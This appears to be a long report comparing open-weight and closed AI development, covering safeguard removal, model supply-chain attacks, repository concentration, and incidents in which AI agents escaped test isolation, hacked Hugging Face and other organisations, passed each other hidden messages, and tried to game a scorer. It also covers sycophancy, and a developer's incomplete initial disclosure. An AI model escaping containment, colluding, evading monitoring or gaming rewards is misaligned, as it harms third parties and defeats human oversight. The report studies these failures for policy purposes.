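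Defenders can use the same models, as Fasano and colleagues accept. A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, without sending secret code to a supplier, and adapt it to its own systems. It also avoids the risk that a closed model's safeguards will misclassify its work as an attack, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Closed-model companies loosen restrictions for vetted defenders, but they choose who qualifies.

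This benefit doesn't necessarily cancel the harm, because a fix protects nobody until it is installed. The $20.40 attack used flaws that were already public, so it threatened mainly people who hadn't updated. Open-weight models therefore help defenders most where patches reach users quickly. Tse and colleagues similarly say that the net effect depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities.

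### Protections before release

Because a developer loses control at release, most useful protection has to come earlier. One option is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less knowledge for anyone to recover. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked well for biology. Models that never saw the relevant texts resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, far more than models whose developers had added safeguards afterwards. One such filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. (Its developer, Kyle O'Brien, is also one of Casper's co-authors.)

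However, an attempt to filter the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and a model trained without information about biological threats can still answer questions about them if someone gives it a textbook. Filtering also doesn't make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. It may hardly help against cyberattacks, because the knowledge needed to attack a program is largely the knowledge needed to repair it, and Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Filtering is therefore a promising protection against biological misuse but a poor one against the danger Anthropic described.

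A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed a release for safety reasons before. Concordia later wrote the risk framework with Z.ai, and the framework cites this release as an example of staging. Neither Concordia nor the framework is therefore an independent source on the release.

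Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and Anthropic's researchers removed most of its effect. Two weeks might be enough to discover a serious problem, but it gives the rest of the world very little time to prepare. A staged release is more useful when the developer is willing to stop at an intermediate stage, such as access for approved users only.

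The most direct protection is for developers to test the worst case before publishing a model. They remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model for harm, and measure what it can then do. Comparing the result with existing models also gives an estimate of marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend such tests and argue that open-weight models should have a lower threshold for what counts as dangerous, because nobody can add controls after release.

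A good result on a worst-case test doesn't prove that a model will stay safe, because somebody may later find a better way to fine-tune it or connect it to tools that didn't exist at release. But unlike a refusal score, the test measures the model that a determined attacker would have, while the developer can still decide not to publish it. Few developers seem to run such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported one before release.

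## Concentration of capability in companies and in shared repositories

Most people who want an open-weight model go to one website, Hugging Face. Critics of open development worry that anyone can download very capable models there, and that a single bad file or break-in could reach a huge number of users. Supporters of openness similarly complain that closed development concentrates power and mistakes in a few companies.

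### What each side fears

Chatham House put the case for open AI in an essay from about 2024, arguing that concentration of power is itself a fundamental risk of AI and that only wider access can reduce it. A school or small business that buys closed AI probably pays one of a few providers and, through it, one of even fewer cloud companies. Licensing AI developers in the name of safety might mainly protect those companies from competition. François and colleagues add that developers who control their own systems are less exposed to unexpected model updates. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users is one example.

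Spreading decisions across many independent providers would make accidents more frequent but smaller. Suppose every provider has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in a given year. If one provider serves everybody, there is a 1% chance that everybody is affected. If 100 independent providers each serve 1% of users, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them makes a mistake, but practically no chance that they all do. The average number of people affected is the same in both cases.

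That is usually a good trade, because people can learn from small accidents. It is a bad one for misuse, since someone who wants help with a biological attack needs only one careless provider out of the hundred. The trade also works only if the providers are independent. If all 100 fine-tuned the same base model, or downloaded it from the same compromised site, one fault could still affect all their users.

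### How concentrated Hugging Face is

Hugging Face held more than 3 million models and had over 18 million users in September 2026, according to Nvidia figures in PetaPixel's *Nvidia Goes All-In on Open AI Models* (2026). Most models on the site are rarely downloaded. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed its download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Models with at least 200 downloads made up less than half of the 1.88 million then on the site but accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

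The researchers also listed the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared repeatedly, so the lists contained only 2,875 different models. These models, about one in every 650, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

No single model dominates, though. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the most popular, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of developers' squared market shares. It is 0.1 for ten equal developers and 1 for a monopoly. The index fell sharply as volunteers began adapting image generators, then started rising again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models became popular.

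The table shows who published the most downloaded models, as a share of downloads.

| Publisher | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Much of what individuals and communities publish is a company's model in another form. The largest publisher of recent models, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, which converts other people's models into formats that run on ordinary computers. DeepSeek had 9.6%. Many people therefore get a model from a middleman, which could alter models from dozens of developers if it were compromised.

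Downloads are a rough measure of use, because some software automatically downloads old models whenever someone tests it. Four of the nine researchers also work for Hugging Face, which gave the team more precise records than the public ones. Open models haven't displaced the big companies overall. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

### Faults that pass from parent to child

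Many of the models on Hugging Face are modified copies of others. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the parent models that developers declare to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations, and some other families had nearly 40 generations. The share of all models that descend from a few base models is hard to establish because many developers don't declare a parent.

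Information is lost when one model is derived from another. A derived model's documentation was about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30% of derived models had text marked as automatically generated. The licence had changed in 15% of some 320,000 pairs of parent and derived models, often from one that restricts certain uses to one that doesn't.

A derived model starts with its parent's weights, and so with its parent's faults. Fine-tuning may remove a fault, but only by luck unless somebody knows about it. Repairs don't travel the same way. A program can often pick up a corrected library in a routine update, whereas the developer of a derived model has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected parent. Suppose half the developers in each generation bother to do so. Five generations down, only about 3% of the lines would have received the repair. (The half is a guess, and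 probably a generous one.)

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged, mostly for faults in the file or its structure rather than in what the model had learned. Developers had used 136 of them as the base for 419 declared derivatives, and the scanner had also flagged 43 of the derivatives, or about 10%. The true share may well be higher. For example, one flagged model, a small classifier that judges the mood of a text, had 24 derivatives. Only four had moved to a safer file format, and nobody had scanned most of the rest.

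The flagged models spread further through ordinary software. Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of them in 5,040 public code repositories. They saw no sign in the recurring code patterns around those references that developers verified where a model came from, and some developers had switched on a setting that lets a model's repository run its own code. The totals somewhat overstate the danger, because the most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face made for testing, and a scanner's flag is often wrong.

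### Scanning for malicious files

Loading a model stored in Pickle, an old file format, can be dangerous because the file contains instructions for rebuilding the model. An attacker can add a command, which the victim's computer runs while opening the file. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the model's numbers. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DITTO* that 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 still contained Pickle files. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM published some of these repositories.

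Most scanners search a model file for suspicious commands without loading it. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, instead ran each model in a monitored process, traced its calls to the operating system, and compared them with 195 known attack patterns. They tested 145,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, Kaggle and ModelScope. The table compares their result with the totals from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) and from MalHug, an earlier academic scanner whose results Ali and Case summarise.

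| Scanner | Models or repositories | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 1.41 million | 51,700 with unsafe or suspicious issues | 1 in 27 |
| MalHug | Over 705,000 | 91 malicious | 1 in 7,700 |
| Ali and Case | 145,000 | 41 malicious | 1 in 3,500 |

The rates differ so much mainly because much of what is labeled "suspicious" never hurts anyone. Even among the 41, only two were real-world malware, or one in 72,500 uploads; the others seem to have been demonstrations. One gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It went undetected for three days and was downloaded 108 times. All 41 were on Hugging Face, but two real attacks are too few to show that the other sites are safer.

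False alarms are the bigger everyday problem. Qin and colleagues examined 8,859 popular Pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result and found 2,998 labelled "caution" and 21 labelled "unsafe", all 21 of which they judged harmless. If a third of files are labelled "caution" and the "unsafe" label is usually wrong, people will learn to ignore both labels.

Hugging Face runs its own scanner alongside those of outside security companies, according to its *Hub documentation*. When a file is flagged, Hugging Face usually shows a warning and leaves the file up, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. JFrog, one of the outside companies, says its scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms. But in the tests in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), JFrog's scanner labelled harmless models "unsafe", and PickleScan, which Hugging Face also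 uses, missed all of the study's attacks. PickleScan detected 56% of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models. Ali and Case had found all 41 with their own tool, so the comparison can't show which malicious models that tool missed.

Shared defences can be a weak point too. Hugging Face had a bot that offered to convert people's Pickle files to Safetensors. The security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could impersonate the bot and propose changes to any model whose owner trusted it, possibly replacing the model. This was a demonstration, but it is the kind of failure that critics of shared repositories worry about.

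Such scanners also check only for hostile code. A poisoned model contains none, so it would pass as a clean Safetensors file.

### The Ultralytics compromise

In December 2024 an attacker got malicious code into a popular AI package without changing the source code that reviewers could read. Ultralytics makes YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in images, and distributes their software through PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Like many projects, Ultralytics used an automated service on GitHub to turn its source code into the package that people install.

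Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub, and each proposal includes the name of the branch that holds the changed code. The attacker put commands in the branch name. One of Ultralytics' automated scripts inserted the name into a command line without checking it, so the build service ran the commands. The commands planted files in a cache, where the service stores files to reuse and save time. The build for Ultralytics' next release used the planted files, and the resulting package installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

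The developers' first attempt at a clean replacement contained the same code because the cache was still contaminated. Two days later, the attacker used a stolen access token to publish two more bad versions directly.

Reading every line of the program's source would have revealed nothing wrong, much as with the XZ Utils backdoor. But openness did help with the diagnosis. A user compared the published package with the public source and reported that they didn't match, which customers of a closed product can't do. The victims were also lucky that the payload was a miner, because people notice when their computers slow down. Code that quietly stole passwords might have gone unnoticed for longer.

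### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal still needs regulators' approval and should close in the first half of 2027, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Nvidia Spends $13 Billion to Buy AI Model Development Platform*.

Hugging Face, often described as the commons of open AI, was already a private company, but its new owner, Nvidia, will have large interests of its own in what developers choose. Nvidia sells most of the chips that run AI models, and it has published more than 500 models on the site, where they compete with everyone else's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, calculates that the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue. Nvidia therefore presumably expects much of the return to come from other sources, such as demand for its chips.

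Jensen Huang of Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and to rival chips and cloud services. The company will keep its brand. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had approached Huang because open-source AI needed more resources.

Early doubts in the press were fairly mild. Attack of the Fanboy wrote that giving one hardware company so much control deserved some reflection, whatever Huang said. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* pointed out that the site's value depends on bringing together different parts of the AI community. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* predicted that more of the platform would rely on Nvidia's resources, despite the promise of choice.

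Nvidia could keep the letter of Huang's promises and still favour its own models, by ranking them higher in searches or making them run best with the default settings. Outsiders would find this hard to prove. However, Nvidia has good reasons to be fair. It gains when people run more models of any kind, and developers could leave if it treated them badly. Most open-source projects stayed on GitHub after Microsoft bought it in 2018. Nvidia can also afford better security, which the site needs after July's break-in.

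### Mirrors, signatures and several hosts

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that AI developers adopt protections used for ordinary software, including signed files and reproducible builds. A signature lets a user confirm that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. If an intruder swapped a model on Hugging Face's servers, a user could detect the change by checking the signature with a key obtained from another source.

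In the Ultralytics attack, signatures could not protect users from the first two malicious versions, because these came from the project's real build service with valid records of their origin. The later two were published with the stolen token and lacked such records, so a user who required the records would have been safe from them.

With a reproducible build, other people can repeat the build and compare the results, which can catch a contaminated build service. This is impractical for training a large model, since hardly anyone could afford to repeat the training and the result would probably differ anyway. Converting a finished model to another format is much cheaper and more predictable. Outsiders could therefore check the conversions made by middlemen such as lmstudio-community, which seems a sensible place to start because so many people rely on them.

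Copies on other sites protect against an outage or an owner who starts removing models. They protect less against tampering. Suppose each of three independent sites has a 1% chance of serving an altered copy. Someone who downloads from one site still has a 1% risk of getting an altered copy, while someone who compares all three would miss the tampering only if every copy had the same alteration, which has at most a one-in-a-million chance. Few people will compare three copies of a very large file, but comparing short fingerprints of the files would work nearly as well.

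Extra hosts also make a bad model harder to withdraw. If a popular model turns out to be poisoned, one dominant site can remove it or warn everyone who visits the model's page, but copies elsewhere stay up until each host acts. Supporters of openness who want extra hosts as protection from Nvidia would have to accept that drawback. Critics who dislike having so much capability in one repository would still find one repository easier to police than twenty.

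## Incidents in open and corporate AI development

In 2023 a researcher found illegal images through the largest dataset published by LAION, the non-profit behind OpenAssistant. The table compares that case with six others on the same questions. The first two cases involve openly published data or code, including the Ultralytics package, which an attacker altered in 2024. The other five are failures in systems that a company controlled. All seven are well documented, but they may not be typical.

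| Incident | What went wrong | Who noticed | How long that took | What the developer published | What changed | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B (2022) | Links to child abuse images | A Stanford researcher | 21 months | The data, later a cleaned version | LAION removed links; old copies remain | LAION; no known penalty |
| Ultralytics (2024) | Hidden mining program | Users | Under a day | Source code and build records | Clean release | Ultralytics; attacker not publicly named |
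| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Flattery | Users | A few days | Two explanations | OpenAI withdrew it for everyone | OpenAI; no penalty for the update itself |
| Grok (May 2025) | Unauthorised instructions | Users | Hours | An explanation and the instructions | xAI reversed the change and added reviews | xAI, which named no one |
| Medicare portal (June 2026) | OpenAI's agent read non-public data | OpenAI | Up to eight weeks | Little until the government spoke | OpenAI promised faster warnings | OpenAI apologised; government taskforce |
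| Hugging Face (July 2026) | OpenAI's agents broke in | Hugging Face | Days | A technical report | Stricter isolation and monitoring | OpenAI; lawsuit pending |
| Anthropic's tests (from April 2026) | Claude models breached three organisations | Apparently Anthropic | Up to four months | Its own disclosure | A pause in some testing | Anthropic; no known penalty |

### Illegal images in a public dataset

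LAION-5B was a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions. LAION published it in March 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that 3,226 entries linked to suspected child sexual abuse material. Outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset as the findings came out.

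Thiel could check the dataset without LAION's permission. He used tools that compare images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a Canadian child-protection organisation helped to verify the matches. A private collection used to train a company's image generator might also contain abuse images, but no outsider could run this check on it.

Still, the links had been public for 21 months, and other researchers had given people a reason to search them by warning in 2021 about explicit and abusive material in a smaller LAION dataset. As with Heartbleed, hardly anyone looked, though many people could have. Browsing wouldn't have been enough anyway, because with about one suspected image in 1.8 million, someone who viewed 10,000 at random would have had roughly a 0.6% chance of seeing one.

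In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset, without 2,236 links that had matched lists from child-protection organisations. People who had already downloaded the old version kept those links unless they chose to replace it, and models already trained on the images didn't change. The company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face at about the same time, but many people already had copies. Nobody can say how many of the abusive images that people have since made with such models resulted even partly from training on the linked images.

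### Faults that ChatGPT and Grok users could see

OpenAI finished releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Users complained within days that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Unlike LAION's repair, the withdrawal reached every ChatGPT user, including those who had not heard of the problem.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release. The company went ahead because its standard tests looked good, a small group of users had liked the new version, and it had no specific test for flattery. Outsiders learned of the testers' doubts only because OpenAI chose to disclose them afterwards, whereas in a project as public as Marin they could have read about them at the time.

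It is also unclear how much harm the flattery did before the quick withdrawal. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT and accuse it of feigning agreeableness and compassion, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those cases concern the chatbot more generally, and the courts have not decided them yet.

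A chatbot's owner normally gives it hidden written instructions before each conversation, and can change its behaviour by editing them, without retraining it. In February 2025, users found that the instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included one to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said the next day that somebody had altered the instructions without authorisation. It promised to review any future change before it was made and to monitor Grok round the clock, and it began publishing the instructions on GitHub.

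Publishing Grok's instructions made xAI more open and took little effort. Readers could now see when xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. But they couldn't confirm that Grok was using the published text. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI said an update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, which readers couldn't have learned from the public file. The instructions were also published too late to prevent the May incident, when the change went through without an ordinary safeguard, mandatory approval by a second employee.

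### The break-in at Hugging Face

Users noticed the faults in ChatGPT and Grok because they were talking to the faulty systems. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in OpenAI's internal testing, which outsiders couldn't see. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. Agents running on those models, mainly an experimental one OpenAI never intended to release, escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

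OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team opened an incident and then rebuilt the affected service. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of that response didn't realise agents had been using the service to leave each other messages. The tests then resumed. Employees had noticed the important facts, but those facts hadn't reached the people deciding whether to continue.

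Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but the company didn't know whose they were. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that OpenAI itself was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they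 had already been cancelled.

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the announcement did not make clear that the victim had published its own notice three days before the alert.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset, which was the most important finding because so many people download models from the site. The agents probably left the public models and datasets alone more because they were after something else than because any barrier stopped them.

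To find out what had happened, Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. They then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

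Hugging Face said that AI-assisted monitoring had raised the alarm before commercial models blocked its requests, and that it then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to reconstruct the intrusion. Perrigo wrote instead that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before they need it, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Access to a closed model with looser restrictions would have solved part of the problem, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face that access after the attack.

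Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret." The incident supports his point about secrecy, since OpenAI's staff missed what another company saw. It doesn't show that publishing the experimental model would have been safer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on the company's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI had left them off to measure what the models could do, and anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave them off too.

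### What the outside investigators could examine

Three outside researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This corrected OpenAI's initial statement that the agents were trying to steal test answers, which they had found a way to produce within hours of making contact with each other.

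About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, although their recorded reasoning often acknowledged that it was outside their task. OpenAI later gave the same motive and added that the agents gained nothing, because the real scorer never made the check they were trying to evade.

Wijk and colleagues could read more than a thousand complete transcripts, far more than most outside reviewers get. But the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' behavior in detail but say almost nothing about why the company had missed the warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators kept the right to say whether anything important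 was missing. They reported that nothing important was missing except in the places they had marked.

OpenAI's own report covers more of the company's conduct, but Forlini noticed that it omits the instructions the researchers gave the agents. It also includes none of the program code that Hugging Face, the victim, had published in its account a month earlier, so Hugging Face gave outside experts more to check than OpenAI did.

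OpenAI's repairs may have improved its ability to detect escaped agents much more than its ability to stop them. The company quarantined the experimental model, restricted internet access, and put more computing power into reading its agents' recorded reasoning. On 20 September, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California's lawyers allege that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

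California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the company's published reports. The court hasn't tested the allegations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the penalties. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, or only $400,000 for 80 violations, though a court might count the violations quite differently.

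### The Medicare portal

Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance system, did not notice its intruder. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending got into a portal for Medicare statistics and read non-public data. The data included aggregate statistics and internal file names, but not patients' records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

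The agency, Services Australia, first heard about it from OpenAI almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released in November:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after that. It used an address meant for security tips from the public.
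- The agency's staff opened the email almost 36 hours later.
- The Prime Minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity officials heard nine days after the email arrived.

So OpenAI was responsible for most, but not all, of the delay. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about both the delay and the choice of address. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his appearance before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October by apologising. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately, and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

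Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI deserves some credit for sending it, since the company found the breach by searching its own records after the attack on Hugging Face and could have kept quiet. But a government shouldn't have to rely on a developer's conscience to learn of a breach of its computers. Australia has set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI broke the law.

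### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed breaches by its models on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission and a day before most of the press coverage. The models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic then paused some of its riskier training and halted outside cyber evaluations, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

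Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The timing of these announcements suggests that OpenAI's admission made it easier, or more urgent, for other companies to look for similar incidents or disclose them. Disclosure is better than silence, but the public learned of the spring breaches only in the summer, because a different company's agents had attacked a victim that was able to notice the attack and willing to disclose it.

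The disclosures make it harder to blame one careless company, because at least three corporate developers had run models with strong hacking abilities in tests that failed to contain them. Neither open-source contributors nor people who had downloaded a model took part in those tests. The risk of this type of accident begins before the developer decides whether to publish the model.

### Which incidents come to light

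A good case report can establish that a failure is possible, show where a warning got lost, and measure how long a repair took, but it can't show how common such failures are. That would require knowing how many incidents never became public, and incidents are missed for different reasons in closed and open systems.

The number of known incidents at closed developers depends heavily on what they disclose. When California sued OpenAI, the company had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents, but the state says it had admitted to more than 80 when questioned. By no means all of these were successful attacks. Even so, an official's questions roughly tripled the known total without any new incidents. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but the public has heard details of only some of these incidents.

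Companies that search hardest for incidents will tend to find the most. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing some 50 petabytes of records. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. This is reassuring if Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI did, but a company that had hardly searched could truthfully say the same. If publishing incidents mostly brings lawsuits and bad headlines, companies have a reason not to look, at least where the law doesn't require them to report what they find.

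When an open model causes harm, there may be nobody who could disclose it. When Hugging Face published its notice, it couldn't tell whether its attacker was using a closed model or an open-weight one. It found out because OpenAI had kept records of what its agents did. If a criminal had run GLM-5.3 on rented computers, Z.ai would have had no such records, and investigators might have had only a list of commands from unknown machines. The case would then have appeared in the statistics as an ordinary cyberattack, if it appeared at all.

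The shortage of famous disasters involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, but it would also be wrong to assume that hidden harm must be large.

Publishing a project's materials makes problems in those materials easier to count. Anyone can search a public dataset again with better tools, or compare a published package with its source code, as an Ultralytics user did. But the harm that people do with the materials on their own computers leaves no public record.

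## Disclosure and legal responsibility

Critics of crowd-built AI see having a company to sue as a major advantage of corporate control. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2026. A company has managers whom a court can question and money to pay fines, while a thousand volunteers in dozens of countries may have no shared funds. But a plaintiff also needs evidence, most of which the company holds, and a law that covers the harm.

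### What companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on disclosure since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives each of 13 companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model or its own conduct. Thirty-four points are for what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing, 30 are for the model and its release, and 36 are for what happens afterwards, including how the company reports security incidents and protects whistleblowers. Publishing the model's weights earns one of the 100 points.

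The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about what went into their models, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. Midjourney and Mistral got none of those points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got three at most. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities.

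Based on the published figures, the five companies with open weights averaged about 50 points and the eight closed companies about 35. IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, account for most of that lead. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. DeepSeek, the median open developer, scored 32, and five of the eight closed companies scored higher.

How much these companies disclose may depend more on who their customers are than on whether they release their weights. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, and so does Writer, a closed developer that also finished in the top three. Business customers may insist on more information because they have to satisfy their own lawyers and auditors.

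Stanford University (2025) distinguishes an open model from a transparent company, which discloses a lot about its practices. Meta, for example, published its main model's weights in both 2023 and 2025, but went from the most transparent to the least of the six companies scored for transparency in all three editions.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling in 2025, but part of the fall is due to a harder test. Wan and colleagues added 55 new questions, kept only 9 unchanged and raised the standard for several others. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Still, some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy it used in training, but in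 2025 it did not.

The index can't be used to compare companies with crowd-built projects, because Wan and colleagues left out non-profit and academic developers. A project like Marin, which publishes its data and its mistakes, would presumably score very well on the first 34 questions. It would probably score badly on the questions about how people use the model, since the project has little way of finding out.

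Companies also share some information only with governments or with each other. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour this private disclosure. Regulators may get the information they need this way, but injured customers won't have access to it.

### How well developers document public models

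Developers on Hugging Face describe a model in a model card, which should cover its purpose, training and limitations. Three large audits have checked what these cards contain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran an automatic tool on every model with more than 100 downloads. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) searched all the cards on the site in July 2024 for sections about risk. A dash in the table means the audit did not report the item.

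| | Chae and colleagues | Erfan and colleagues | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models or cards examined | 500 | 97,940 | 461,181 |
| State a licence | 85.0% | 73.1% | – |
| Name datasets | – | 39.4% | – |
| Describe technical limitations | – | 16.7% | – |
| Include something on safety or risk | 75.2% | 9.8% | 14% |
| Have a policy on acceptable use | 21.2% | – | – |

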